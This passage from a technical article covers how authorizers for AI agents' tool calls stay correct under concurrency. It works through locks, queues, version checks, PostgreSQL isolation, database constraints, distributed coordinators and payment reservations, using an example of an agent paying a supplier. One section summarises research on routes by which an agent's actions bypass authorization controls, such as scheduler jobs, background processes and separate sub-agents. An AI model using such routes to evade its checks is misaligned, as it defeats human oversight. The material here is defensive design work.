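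Muruaga's proof for prohibited pairs has the same form. Peng proves a more general result for any policy whose keys cover its reads and writes, provided the protected step includes the action's change to the policy data.

The argument also covers limits. If every step permits a call only when the stored total plus the new amount stays within the limit, and then stores the new total, the total can never exceed the limit, no matter how many agents send requests.

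The theorem does not apply to this guarantee because the rule depends only on the history, which only the authorizer changes, so the authorizer can delay any event that could alter the answer. The permit also stays valid under this rule while the payment waits for the evening batch, because the stored entry stops Dana from changing V's bank details later in that cycle. The entry does not protect against changes that others make, such as the finance director withdrawing Dana's authority.

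The third condition is easy to overlook. If the authorizer reports a permit while the database is still storing the entry, and the write then fails, the payment goes ahead but is missing from the history, so the authorizer would permit a later request to change the bank details.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The assumption that every relevant call goes through the check is probably the one that fails most easily. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares eight system designs, most of which place a control somewhere along those routes. According to its analysis, five routes bypass every design except one that monitors the operating system's kernel. These include jobs that an agent hands to a scheduler and background processes that keep running after their call has returned. The standard test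 exercised only four of the 15 routes, so much of this rests on analysis of the designs. Kernel monitoring records nearly all activity but doesn't include the content of the calls, so its records would not show which supplier a payment was for.

According to Toyoda and colleagues, a control inside the agent software checks a sub-agent's calls if the sub-agent sends them through the same component or inherits the control's configuration. A sub-agent on a separate service may do neither, so its calls may go unchecked. *CONTINUITY* therefore recommends testing whether an agent can reach an effect by any route, rather than reviewing the list of registered tools. A company can close many routes by giving the passwords for the bank and the supplier register only to the enforcement point. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a system that keeps credentials away from the agent in this way.

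People's actions have to go through the check as well. If Dana changes V's bank details by hand in a web form that does not report to the authorizer, Dana's agent can still get permission to pay V. Peng excludes direct database writes and administrative scripts from the guarantee for the same reason, unless they use the same coordination.

**The identities in the key must be correct.** The authorizer should take the person's identity from verified credentials and never from an argument the model filled in, because a model that can name anyone as the person it acts for can choose whose history applies. If one person has two accounts, the authorizer may also check an incomplete history, even without any deception.

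**Each key has one authoritative history.** Companies often copy a database to several servers, and some copies can lag behind others. Fernandez warns that two evaluators reading different copies may reach different decisions about the same agent at the same moment, and leaves the storage layer to prevent this. Two authorizer servers are safe if both check and write to the same up-to-date record. Histories for different keys can be on different servers, but a call that needs several keys then requires coordination between those servers.

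## Making conflicting calls wait: queues and locks

The simplest way to keep two conflicting decisions from overlapping is to make one of them wait. Dana's company could start by stopping the agents from sending sensitive calls in parallel. The application would run the two supplier tools one after the other, and the orchestrator would start the second sub-agent only after the first had finished. This is a small change, but it doesn't help if the agent software checks a whole batch of calls before running any of them, because the decisions have already been made by then. It also doesn't cover Dana's other sessions.

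The authorizer can enforce the order itself by putting all requests into one queue. A single worker process takes each request in turn, reads the history, decides, and stores any permit before starting the next. This guarantees serial equivalence because the decisions happen one at a time. But unrelated calls also have to wait, and Decat rejected a central, sequential authorizer for large online services because it cannot scale with the application.

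If each conflict key has its own queue, only calls that could conflict wait for each other. A dispatcher sends every call with the key "Dana, V, this cycle" to the same worker, and calls with other keys can go to other workers. A lock for each key has the same effect without a dispatcher. Any server can then handle any call once it holds the lock for that call's key.

### The locked step

```
function handle(call):
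    keys = sort(conflict_keys(call))
    try:
        for each key in keys:
            lock(key)                   # wait if another call holds it
        history = read_history(call)
        decision = evaluate(rules, call, history)
        if decision is PERMIT:
            store(history_entry(call))  # return only when safely stored
    finally:
        unlock every key held           # runs even after an error

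    if decision is PERMIT:
        release(call)
    else:
        return_denial(call)
```

In the earlier timeline, the authorizer took 40 ms to handle the change of V's bank details, and the payment call arrived 15 ms after it started. With the lock, the payment call waits the remaining 25 ms. The authorizer then reads the history, finds the change and denies the payment. Calls about other suppliers don't have to wait.

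The function must safely store the entry before it unlocks, or the next call could read a history without it. If storing fails, the function stops with an error and never releases the call. It releases the call after unlocking, so a slow connection to the bank does not keep other calls waiting.

A call must acquire the lock before it reads the history, but under some database settings it can still read old data. These settings give each transaction a fixed snapshot of the data, taken at its first query. If that query waits for the lock, the next read still returns the history from before the wait. A setting that gives every query the latest stored data avoids this problem.

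### Locking a row that does not exist

Many databases can lock the rows that a query returns, but locking Dana's history entries for V before checking them doesn't stop another call from adding a new one. Before Dana's first action in the cycle, there are no such entries. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the query then locks nothing, and both calls go ahead with an empty history, just as they did without a lock.

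MySQL's default setting also locks the gap where a missing row would go. But two calls can hold that gap lock at the same time and then block each other when they try to insert. The database breaks the deadlock by making one call fail, so the rule holds, but the application needs to retry.

Locking something that certainly exists is safer. The company can keep a table with one row per conflict key and lock the relevant row, using a uniqueness constraint to prevent two simultaneous calls from creating the same row twice. It can instead lock Dana's row in the staff table, which needs no new table but makes all of Dana's calls wait for each other. It can also use a named lock, which the database grants on an identifier rather than on a row. Named locks only block programs that request them, so every program that writes the history has to use the same names.

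### Deadlock between batches

Suppose one of Dana's agents submits a batch of payments to V and W, while another submits a batch of changes to the bank details of W and V. If each batch locks its suppliers in the order listed, the first may lock V and wait for W while the second locks W and waits for V, so neither can continue.

Locking the keys in sorted order prevents deadlock, because each call then waits only for a key that sorts after all the keys it already holds. A deadlock requires a ring of calls, each waiting for a key that the next one holds. Each key in that ring would have to sort after the one before it, including the first after the last, which is impossible.

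The authorizer needs the complete list of keys before it takes the first lock. If evaluating the rules reveals another key, the authorizer should release all its locks and start again with the longer list.

A deadlock can also arise over a single key. Databases commonly offer shared locks, which several readers can hold at once, and exclusive locks for writing. If both of Dana's calls take a shared lock to read the history and then request an exclusive lock to store a permit, each waits for the other to release its shared lock. A call that may lead to a new entry should take the exclusive lock from the start.

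### Locks that expire

A server may crash while holding a lock, so lock services that are separate from the database often let locks expire after a set time. This is dangerous if the server has only paused, for example while its virtual machine was moving to other hardware, because when it resumes it carries on as though it still held the lock.

A fencing number guards against this. The lock service attaches a number to every lock it grants, always higher than the last. The storage system keeps the highest number it has received for each key and refuses any write that carries a lower one. With a lock that lasts ten seconds, Dana's two calls might go as follows:

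| Time | Server 1, payment | Server 2, change of bank details | Highest number in storage |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 s | Gets the lock with number 33 and reads an empty history | | 33 |
| 1 s | Pauses | | 33 |
| 10 s | Lock expires | | 33 |
| 11 s | | Gets the lock with number 34 and reads an empty history | 34 |
| 12 s | | Stores the change | 34 |
| 13 s | Resumes and tries to store the payment with number 33; storage refuses | | 34 |

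Each server has to send its number when it reads as well as when it writes. Otherwise, server 1 could resume between server 2's read and write. Storage would not yet have received number 34, so it would accept server 1's payment, and server 2 would then store its change based on an outdated read. Having server 1 check the time before writing does not help, because it could pause again right after the check.

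Fencing is unnecessary if the same database transaction holds the lock and writes the history entry. The database releases the lock when it ends the transaction, so a late server has no open transaction to write in. For most builders, this is a good reason to keep locks and history in one database.

### Early authorizers with locks

Researchers built authorizers of this kind almost 20 years before the agent designs. *Providing Secure Coordinated Access to Grid Services* (Chadwick, Su and Laborde, 2006) describes one for grid computing, where several organisations pool their machines. Each site had its own authorizer, and a shared database held the history, such as how much storage a user had already taken. A coordinating component locked and read the relevant values, obtained a decision, stored the update, removed the locks and only then let the request through. If a value did not exist,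 the database service created it on the first read. The demonstration simulated a cash machine with a daily limit of £250 that applied across all the machines a customer used.

Chadwick and colleagues also considered holding the locks until the user's action finished, but warned that this could create an unacceptable bottleneck because grid jobs can run for hours or days. Another option in their design releases the locks before the action and updates the history afterwards. They discuss the risk that the late update fails, but this order also reopens the gap between checking the history and recording the action.

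Dhankhar, Kaushik and Wijesekera, in *XACML Policies for Exclusive Resource Usage*, extended the XACML policy language so that a rule can name the locks it needs. To enforce a rule against holding two conflicting roles, the authorizer locks the user's list of sessions, checks it, adds the new role and unlocks it. A lock manager grants the locks, and if a lock is already taken, the request fails immediately instead of waiting.

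Requests that never wait cannot deadlock. But if two of them need the same two locks, each may get one and fail to get the other, so neither task goes ahead even though the rule allows one of them to. Dhankhar and colleagues return a "cannot process" error in this case. An authorizer for agents should likewise keep "busy, try again" separate from a denial, or the model may tell Dana that the payment is forbidden.

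Bui and colleagues judged that closely related designs by both groups would scale poorly, because every decision depended on a central database or lock manager. They did not measure either design. Decat objected to ordinary database transactions on similar grounds. The facts for one decision may come from both a staff directory and an application database, and a transaction across the two is slow. Databases that guarantee up-to-date reads may also send all such transactions through a single server.

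These objections apply more to central components than to waiting itself. Bui and colleagues divide the records among several coordinators, each of which handles one incoming message at a time. The coordinators also queue some conflicting requests, because a steady stream of reads could otherwise delay an update indefinitely. They argue that this queue cannot cause a deadlock because queued requests are always newer than the request they wait for.

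### How long an agent's lock should last

The authorizer should hold the lock only while it makes the decision, from reading the history to storing the new entry. According to *Position*, model inference takes seconds to minutes, while tool execution takes milliseconds. If an agent held the lock from when it began thinking about V until it had paid, every conflicting call would wait for the model to finish reasoning. *Position* adds that a model needs far more skill to manage locks itself than to work within a system that handles them out of sight. The authorizer also shouldn't hold a lock while a person considers an approval. It can ask for the approval first, then take the lock and check the history.

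Lyu, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of holding locks for a whole agent task. Their system, CoAgent, coordinates agents that work on the same files, records or machines. They begin with a failure on a live Kubernetes cluster, where a faulty update had left three services running the wrong image (packaged version of the software). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to create a canary (a trial copy that later receives a little live traffic) for one of the three, using whatever image that service was running.

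Agent A listed the services before the canary existed. Agent B read the faulty image at 4.5 seconds and used it to create the canary at 6.1 seconds. Agent A repaired the three services on its list at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the right image. As with Dana's calls, each agent read before the other wrote. They also changed different objects, so giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented the failure.

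For the full experiment, Lyu and colleagues took five simulated office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing benchmarks, and wrote a conflicting task for a second agent in each case. They ran every pair ten times under each of five methods:

- **Serial:** one agent works after the other.
- **Uncoordinated:** both agents work at once without any checks.
- **Two-phase locking:** an agent takes a shared lock before each read and an exclusive lock before each write, and keeps them all until its task ends.
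- **Optimistic control:** agents work without locks, and an agent starts again if another has changed something it relied on.
- **CoAgent's own method:** the system fixes an order for the agents in advance and notifies the later agent when the earlier one changes something it has read. The notified agent decides what to repair.

| Method | Correct results, ten workloads | Speed compared with serial | Token cost compared with serial | Canary example |
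| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Serial | Reference | 1× | 1× | 50.2 s, correct |
| Uncoordinated | 13% of trials | About 1.5× | Close to 1× | 31.8 s, wrong |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than uncoordinated | 1.04× | Substantially above 1× | 53.1 s, correct |
| Optimistic control | Far more than uncoordinated | 0.93× | 1.83× | 63.7 s, correct |
| CoAgent's own method | Within 5% of serial | 1.4× | 1.15× | 32.8 s, correct |

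Two-phase locking saved almost no time because it caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial. The agents read widely at the start and took many shared locks, then blocked each other when they tried to write. In the canary example, the system broke the deadlock by undoing agent B's work and restarting it, and agent B spent about 21 seconds suspended. Optimistic control averaged 0.95 restarts per trial. In the same example, it discarded about 32 seconds of agent B's work because agent B had begun by reading the whole cluster and all three repairs conflicted with that read.

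CoAgent's method needed only a notification and one corrective command, which together took 6.4 seconds. It can also undo writes that arrive in the wrong order, using a reverse operation that each tool prepares in advance. Payments and outgoing emails cannot be undone this way, so CoAgent holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

These figures do not measure how a short authorization lock would perform. Agent B was suspended for 21 seconds, more than 500 times as long as the 40 ms that Dana's authorizer holds a lock. The deadlocks came from shared locks that agents acquired as they worked, whereas the authorizer can take a few exclusive locks in sorted order. Lyu and colleagues also chose the task pairs for their conflicts, so ordinary work would probably cause fewer deadlocks and restarts.

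CoAgent's own method would not safely replace the lock either. In five of its 100 trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the change affected its task. That may be tolerable when agents repair servers, but an authorization rule should not depend on a model's judgement of whether a conflict matters.

CoAgent requires every tool to declare what it reads and writes. This would suit an authorizer well, because its builder needs the same information to choose conflict keys. In a separate test without competing agents, an agent with such tools solved 63 of 71 cluster tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an unrestricted command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the tool list, which served as a checklist of likely faults.

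### When one queue is enough

Many companies can use a single queue instead of a lock for each key. At 40 ms per decision, a single queue can handle 25 decisions a second. A company with 1,000 pairs of bank-details changes and payments a day needs 2,000 decisions, or 80 seconds of work spread over eight hours. If an orchestrator sends 40 calls at once, the last one gets its answer after 1.6 seconds, which is short compared with the time the models spend on inference.

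In return, the builder doesn't have to choose the right locking keys, lock missing rows or maintain a lock order. The authorizer must still search the right person's history and have only one active worker, even when a standby server takes over from one that seems to have failed. That server may only have paused, so the standby needs a higher fencing number, just as a new lock holder does. Slow steps, such as a person's approval or a check by another model, should finish before the request joins the queue, because one delayed decision holds up every request behind it.

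## Deciding without locks and checking for conflicts before commit

The authorizer can also handle both of Dana's calls at once by using an optimistic check. It reads the history and decides on each call without taking a lock. Before it commits a permit, or stores it permanently, it checks that nothing it read has changed. If something has, it decides again.

The company can use the same table with one row per conflict key that it would use for locking, and add a version number that rises with every new history entry. The two calls from the earlier timeline then go as follows:

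| Time | Change of V's bank details | Payment to V | Version |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 ms | Authorizer reads version 0 and an empty history | | 0 |
| 15 ms | | Authorizer reads version 0 and an empty history | 0 |
| 40 ms | Version is still 0, so the system stores the change | | 1 |
| 55 ms | | Version is no longer 0, so the authorizer starts again and finds the change | 1 |
| 85 ms | | Authorizer denies the payment | 1 |

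With a lock, the denial would come at 70 ms, so handling the conflict takes 15 ms longer here. But no call waits while another is being decided, and there is no lock to expire. If a server pauses after reading, the version check stops it from storing an outdated permit when it resumes.

The second attempt repeats only the authorizer's decision and reuses the payment call the model has already produced. Lyu and Zhang's poor results for optimistic control are weak evidence about how this design would perform, because in their tests a conflict also discarded the model's reasoning.

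```
function handle(call):
    repeat up to MAX_TRIES times:
        version  = read_version(key(call))
        history  = read_history(call)
        decision = evaluate(rules, call, history)
        if decision is DENY:
            return_denial(call)
            return
        if store_if_unchanged(key(call), version, history_entry(call)):
            release(call)
            return
    return_busy(call)               # not a denial
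```

The function has to read the version before the history. If a new entry arrives between the two reads, the authorizer has an old version number and a newer history, which at worst causes a needless retry. If the function read the history first, the authorizer would have an outdated history and a current version number, and the check would pass. A denial needs no version check as long as the entry that caused it stays in the history.

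The final check and the write must be a single operation. In `store_if_unchanged`, the database raises the version only if it still has the expected value, and adds the history entry in the same transaction. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on PostgreSQL with 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. In their scripted tests, a second program could change the data just before the write. A separate check followed by an unconditional write produced unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, the same share as no check at all, while a version check inside the write produced no unsafe results.

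The authorizer must also use the version it recorded itself. Some interfaces expect the caller to supply the version, and a model may get it wrong. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a version other than the one it was shown in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes another program had just advanced the row to the version the model gave, so the check passed. With this model, 14.7% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software recorded the version.

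Version checks also fail on harmless changes. If Dana's agents pay two of V's invoices at once, the second payment fails its version check even though the rule allows both. Zheng and colleagues' version check blocked 80% of the harmless changes in their tests because a failed check ended the attempt. Dana's authorizer decides again after a failed check, so a harmless change adds only one more decision.

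It should do this without involving the model. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed, and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the agents repeated the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. Telling them which condition had failed and its current value cut this to 1.6%.

### Write skew under snapshot isolation

Ordinary database transactions can catch some conflicts. Many databases offer snapshot isolation, where each transaction reads from a fixed copy of the data. If two overlapping transactions change the same row, the database makes one of them fail. In PostgreSQL, this setting is called Repeatable Read.

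The transaction for each of Dana's two calls searches for the conflicting duty, finds nothing in its snapshot, and inserts its own row. The database finds no row that both transactions changed, so it commits both. This anomaly, called write skew, occurs when two transactions read overlapping data and each then writes something that should have affected the other's decision. Searching again before the commit doesn't help, because the snapshot stays the same. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, Repeatable Read still allows such anomalies.

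The PostgreSQL wiki's *SSI* page gives a banking example of the same failure. A bank lets a customer withdraw up to the combined balance of their accounts. The customer has $500 in each of two accounts and requests $900 from each at the same time. Each transaction reads a total of $1,000 and deducts from a different account. Under Repeatable Read, both can succeed, which leaves the customer $800 overdrawn.

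Putting the search and the write into one statement may not help either. Zheng and colleagues tested a command that deleted a file only if no reference to it existed. In each of 100 trials, another transaction locked the file's row, inserted a reference, and committed while the command was waiting for that row. The command deleted the file every time, because its search could use data from before the commit. When the deletion locked the file's row first and searched in a new statement, it never deleted a file in use.

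The version row also solves the problem under snapshot isolation, because both of Dana's transactions must update the row for "Dana, V, this cycle", and the database detects conflicting updates to the same row.

### Serializable isolation in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL's strictest setting, Serializable, catches write skew without a version row. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Serializable* page, a transaction that works correctly alone will work correctly alongside other serializable transactions, or the database will roll it back with an error. PostgreSQL does this by tracking what each transaction reads and looking for dangerous combinations of reads and writes.

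The tracking includes searches that find nothing. EnterpriseDB's *SERIALIZABLE in PostgreSQL 11... and beyond* describes a program that checks whether a classroom is free at a certain time and finds no booking. If another transaction then adds such a booking, PostgreSQL can detect that the new booking would have matched the search. Dana's calls follow the same pattern. The first to commit succeeds, and the other fails with error code 40001.

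The authorizer then has to retry. PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* page says that a program must repeat the complete transaction, including the logic that decides what to write. PostgreSQL does not retry automatically because it could not guarantee a correct result. If Dana's authorizer only repeated the insert, it would store the payment based on the old decision. It has to reread the history and reapply the rule, and this time it finds the change. It also has to wait for the commit before releasing any call, because the results of a failed transaction are invalid.

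Every program that reads or writes the relevant data has to use the setting. In the wiki's example, one transaction makes someone the manager of a project while another removes that person's status as a project manager. If either runs at a weaker setting, both can commit. A web form that records bank-details changes at PostgreSQL's default setting would let transactions break Dana's rule in the same way.

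Even transactions that only read can need protection. In another of the wiki's examples, a clerk is adding a receipt to a batch when a supervisor closes the batch and prints a report. The report omits the receipt, which then appears in the closed batch. Under Serializable, PostgreSQL cancels the clerk's transaction, and the retry puts the receipt in the next batch. An audit report could likewise omit a payment made as a cycle closes.

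*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* found a related gap in snapshot isolation among agents. In three sessions, one agent read a ticket and handed it on before another agent revised it. Snapshot isolation did not check the first agent's read because that agent had written nothing.

Serializable isolation does not extend to facts outside the database. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that relies on a supplier's certificate. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is working, the database can still commit the order. Similarly, Dana's history is in the database, but Dana's authority to pay suppliers may be recorded in a staff directory that the transaction does not cover.

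### Using a uniqueness constraint

For Dana's rule, a database constraint can replace both the version check and the search. The company makes the principal, supplier and cycle the table's unique key, and stores the duty as an ordinary value:

```
CREATE TABLE duties (
    principal text, supplier text, cycle text,
    duty text NOT NULL,
    PRIMARY KEY (principal, supplier, cycle)
);

INSERT INTO duties VALUES ('Dana', 'V', '2026-12', 'pay')
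ON CONFLICT (principal, supplier, cycle) DO NOTHING;

SELECT duty FROM duties
WHERE principal = 'Dana' AND supplier = 'V' AND cycle = '2026-12';
```

Only one row can exist for Dana, V and this cycle. If the change and the payment arrive together, the second insert waits until the first transaction ends. If the first commits, the second inserts nothing, and its SELECT returns the duty that Dana already has. The authorizer permits the call if that duty matches the request and denies it otherwise. Dana can therefore pay V several times in a cycle but cannot also change V's bank details. The duty must stay out of the unique key, or the table would accept one row for each duty.

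This works at PostgreSQL's default isolation level, where the SELECT reads the latest committed data. At stricter levels the insert may fail with an error, in which case the authorizer has to retry. The PostgreSQL wiki recommends such constraints wherever they work because they are generally faster, easier to maintain and less prone to bugs. A constraint also applies to every program that writes to the table, even if the program's developer doesn't know about the rule.

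The table above holds one row per key, so individual payments need a separate table. In PostgreSQL, one table can do both jobs if it has an exclusion constraint, which rejects a new row that conflicts with an existing one in a specified way. Postgres Pro's *btree_gist* page gives the example of a constraint that allows only one kind of animal in each zoo cage. Dana's company could reject any row that has the same principal, supplier and cycle as an existing row but a different duty. Once a principal had paid V, the table would accept more payments to V by that principal in the same cycle but reject a change to V's bank details.

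For the Chinese Wall rule, the key is the analyst and the group of competitors, and the stored value is the company. The first permitted request for Bank A's files stores "Bank A". Later requests for Bank A match that value, but a request for Bank B conflicts with it. If a client belongs to two groups, the authorizer inserts two rows in one transaction, in sorted order to avoid deadlock, and rolls back both if either conflicts.

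The design works only if each duty that can be stored conflicts with all the others. Suppose the company adds a third duty, approving V's invoices, which conflicts with paying V but not with changing its bank details. Storing a single duty would then forbid combining invoice approval with bank-detail changes, which the rule allows. The company would need a separate key for each conflicting pair.

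Limits on totals need another method. In Peng's example of two transfers under one team budget, neither transfer conflicts with any one row, because only their sum breaks the limit. The company can keep the total in one row and use an update that adds the amount only if the result stays within the limit. This doesn't work for a rolling 30-day limit, because payments older than 30 days must drop out of the total even when nobody updates the row, so a rolling limit needs a lock, a version check or serializable isolation.

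Constraints also move the rule out of the policy and into the database's structure. Peng similarly objects to hand-written transactions because they put the rule in trusted code, where policy authors cannot easily review or change it. For a simple, stable rule like Dana's, that drawback seems acceptable.

### Decat's coordinator

Decat designed an optimistic check that runs outside the database and published work on it in 2013 and 2015. It is meant for online services that get more requests than one strictly consistent database can handle. An optimistic check suits authorization well because the authorizer makes all its history updates after its last read. A coordinator can check for conflicts after that read and before the first update, so it never has to undo a stored update.

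Decat also expected few conflicts, since honest users rarely open two competitors' files at the same time. That assumption is weaker for agents, because an orchestrator can routinely send such calls together. For Dana's two calls, though, a conflict requires only one more decision.

In the central version, one coordinator manages several workers, which evaluate the rules. The history consists of attributes, or stored properties, of the subject (whoever makes the request) and the resource (whatever the request concerns). A request goes through these steps:

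1. The enforcement point sends the coordinator a request that names the subject, here Dana, and the resource, V.
2. The coordinator gives the request a number and starts a list of attributes of Dana and V that change from now on.
3. A worker reads the attributes it needs and evaluates the rules.
4. The worker returns its decision, the attributes it read and the updates to make.
5. The coordinator checks whether any attribute the worker read is on the list.
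6. If none is, the coordinator stores the updates, adds them to the lists of other unfinished requests about Dana or V, and returns the decision. Otherwise, it clears the list and sends the request to a worker again.

Suppose both of Dana's calls read Dana's empty history and the result for the change arrives first. The coordinator stores the change and adds Dana's history to the payment's list. When the payment's result arrives, the coordinator finds the conflict and restarts the evaluation, which ends in a denial. If all of Dana's past actions are in one attribute, a payment to W can also cause a restart, which adds work but does not change the decision.

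The workers may read from copies of the database that lag behind, so the coordinator keeps recent updates in a cache and attaches them to each new request about the same subject or resource. It must keep them longer than the longest possible lag. If it drops Dana's change after five seconds and a copy lags by eight, a payment that arrives six seconds after the change can be approved based on an outdated history. The coordinator won't detect the error, because the change came before the payment's list began.

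### Two coordinators for one request

A single coordinator eventually becomes a bottleneck, so Decat also designed a distributed version. A calculation on each identifier assigns every subject and every resource to one coordinator. Dana's coordinator and V's coordinator then share the work:

1. Dana's coordinator receives the request, starts a list for Dana, attaches recent updates and forwards the request to V's coordinator.
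2. V's coordinator does the same for V and passes the request to a worker.
3. The worker sends its result to Dana's coordinator, which checks Dana's attributes for conflicts.
4. If it finds none, Dana's coordinator makes the updates to Dana's attributes tentatively and asks V's coordinator to check V's attributes.
5. If V's coordinator finds no conflict either, it stores the updates to V and confirms.
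6. Dana's coordinator makes the tentative updates final and returns the decision.

While Dana's coordinator waits for an answer, evaluations of her new requests include the tentative updates, so a second call cannot be approved based on the old history. If V's coordinator reports a conflict, Dana's coordinator restarts the request and any other evaluation that used the tentative updates. A builder should hold back any decision that relied on a tentative update until that update is final. Otherwise, the authorizer could deny a payment because of a change that never went through.

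Every request goes to the subject's coordinator before the resource's, and messages between coordinators must arrive in the order they were sent. The subject must be Dana, not the sub-agent. Otherwise, the two calls could go to different coordinators with separate histories.

### FACADE's timestamps and versions

In 2017, Bui and colleagues published FACADE, a protocol that needs fewer messages before the caller gets an answer. It also assigns each subject and resource to one coordinator and uses a cache to hide database lag. But it orders requests by timestamp, and the first coordinator to receive a request assigns that timestamp.

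FACADE keeps old versions of each attribute. Every version carries the timestamp of the request that wrote it and the latest timestamp of any request that has read it. Two rules then apply:

- A request reads the newest version that is no later than its own timestamp.
- A request can write only if no request with a later timestamp has read the version it would replace. Otherwise, it restarts with a new timestamp.

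The coordinator also tracks unfinished requests that might still read a version. Before a write, it waits for any of these with a later timestamp to finish.

Suppose the change of V's bank details has timestamp 0 and the payment has timestamp 15, and both read Dana's empty history. The result for the change arrives at 40 ms, but the coordinator holds it because the payment is unfinished. The payment's result arrives at 55 ms. No request with a later timestamp has read the empty history, so the coordinator stores the payment. The change must now restart because the payment, which has a later timestamp, read the empty history that the change would replace. On the second attempt, the worker finds the payment and denies the change.

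Decat's coordinator would have permitted the change and denied the payment, because it favours whichever result arrives first. Both outcomes satisfy serial equivalence.

The order of the last steps in FACADE's published pseudocode can make a change wait forever. The pseudocode adds the new version first and then looks up the version that the request read. If the request has read and updated the same attribute, as Dana's payment does, the lookup returns the new version. The change would then keep waiting because the old version still lists the payment as unfinished. Looking up the old version before adding the new one avoids this.

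A request that writes nothing never has to restart, because the version it needs remains available and the second rule stops earlier requests from changing what it should have read. The worker can therefore send the answer straight to the caller. The same applies to denials, since they add nothing to the history.

The timestamps depend on the coordinators' clocks, so if one clock is slow, a new request can get an earlier timestamp than a request that has already finished. A read-only request may then get an answer based on an outdated history. The result still matches some one-at-a-time order, but not the order in which the requests happened. Peng's correctness condition excludes this by requiring a call that begins after another has ended to come later in the one-at-a-time order too.

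### What each protocol can handle

| | Decat's coordinator | FACADE |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Requests that can starve | Those that read an attribute others keep updating | Those that update an attribute others keep reading |
| Protection against starvation | None | Coordinators delay some newer reads |
| Objects one request can update | The subject and the resource | One of the two |
| Can the same object be a subject and a resource? | No | Yes |
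| Recovery from crashes | Future work | Brief outline |

A request starves if it keeps restarting or waiting while others go ahead. Under Decat's protocol, a shared budget is the most likely cause, because every permitted payment updates the total that the next decision must read. Bui and colleagues consider the risk acceptable when updates are rare. A builder who expects frequent payments from a shared budget could let a request take a lock after a few failed attempts.

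FACADE has the opposite weakness. If many agents keep checking a supplier's status, an update to that status may have to wait or restart repeatedly. The coordinator therefore delays newer requests that might read the attribute when it is the first to receive a request that may update the attribute, or when it is holding a finished result until earlier reads are complete.

Restarts were rare in Bui and colleagues' tests. With 5,000 requests spread over 1,000 objects, each protocol restarted one request. With 200 objects, FACADE restarted 16 and Decat's protocol restarted six. Those requests were random, but an orchestrator's calls often concern the same person and supplier.

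FACADE lets each request update only one object, which was enough for every example policy that Bui and colleagues found in the papers they cite. But a video service might limit both how many films each viewer watches and how often each film is played, so each play would update both the viewer and the film. Decat's protocol can handle this, while FACADE would need an extension that Bui and colleagues mention but do not describe.

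Both protocols assume that a decision involves at most two objects. If Dana's payment also counts towards the team's budget, it involves three objects (Dana, V and the team). A payment run for 40 suppliers involves more. A single database has no such limit, because one transaction can check all the keys.

Decat's ban on objects that are both subject and resource could also matter in an office. Dana is the subject when paying V but the resource when a human-resources agent edits Dana's staff record. FACADE allows an object to be both.

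Neither design fully handles crashes. A restarted coordinator has lost its cache of recent updates, so it should wait out the longest possible database lag before accepting requests. A replacement coordinator also needs the same protection against a paused predecessor as a standby server for a single queue does.

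## Reserving a duty before the action runs

With a lock, a version check or a constraint, the authorizer stores Dana's payment in the history before the bank receives it. If the bank then rejects the payment because V's account number is wrong, the history still shows a payment, and Dana cannot correct the number for the rest of the cycle. A reservation solves this problem by making the history entry provisional. The system confirms the entry if the payment succeeds and releases it if the payment fails. The authorizer must still check for conflicts and store the entry in one step.

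### The four states of a reservation

| Current state | Event | Next state |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | The authorizer permits the call | Reserved |
| Reserved | The outside system reports that the action took effect | Confirmed |
| Reserved | Evidence shows that the action has not happened and cannot happen later | Released |
| Reserved | The call may have gone out, but no clear answer arrives | Unknown |
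| Unknown | An inquiry finds that the action took effect | Confirmed |
| Unknown | An inquiry rules out the action, including a late one | Released |

Dana's payment to V could go in three ways:

| | Success | Clean failure | Lost reply |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 09:00 | Authorizer reserves the payment | Authorizer reserves the payment | Authorizer reserves the payment |
| 09:01 | Bank makes the payment | Bank rejects the account number | Connection drops after sending |
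| State | Confirmed | Released | Unknown |
| 09:05, request to change V's bank details | Denied for this cycle | Permitted | Refused for now |

After the lost reply, the system checks whether the bank made the payment. If it did, the system confirms the entry and the refusal becomes final. If the bank can show that it has not paid and will not pay, the system releases the entry and the change can go ahead.

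Some error messages leave it unclear whether the action happened. A rejected account number means that the bank made no payment, but a general server error can arrive after the bank has already booked one, so a general server error should lead to the unknown state.

A server can also crash between reserving the payment and sending it. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) have the system store a mark just before it sends a call. After a restart, the system can release any reservation without a mark, but it treats the outcome of a marked one as unknown. If the system stored the mark after sending, a crash between the two steps would make a sent payment look unsent.

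*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence in a program that checks agents' tool calls against a formal policy. The program records a reservation before the tool runs and a success, a failure or an unknown outcome afterwards. If the outcome is unknown, the program keeps the reservation, still counts any quota it used, and does not retry automatically.

### When a pending action counts as done

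Until the outcome of a pending action is clear, the authorizer must decide whether to count it as part of the history, and the answer depends on the rule. Let C be the set of confirmed actions and P the set of pending ones, whether reserved or unknown. Each pending action may or may not turn out to have happened, so the true history is C plus some subset of P. A permit is safe only if it would be correct for every such subset.

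A prohibition allows an action only if a conflicting action *a* has not happened. This is true in every possible history only if *a* is in neither C nor P. A prerequisite allows an action only if a required action *a* has happened, which is true in every possible history only if *a* is in C. A pending action therefore counts as done for a prohibition and as not done for a prerequisite.

Suppose Dana's company also requires a colleague to complete a review before Dana's agent makes any payment above 10,000 euros. An authorizer that treats all pending actions alike breaks one rule or the other:

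| Treatment of pending actions | Rule about bank details | Rule about reviews |
| :- | :- | :- |
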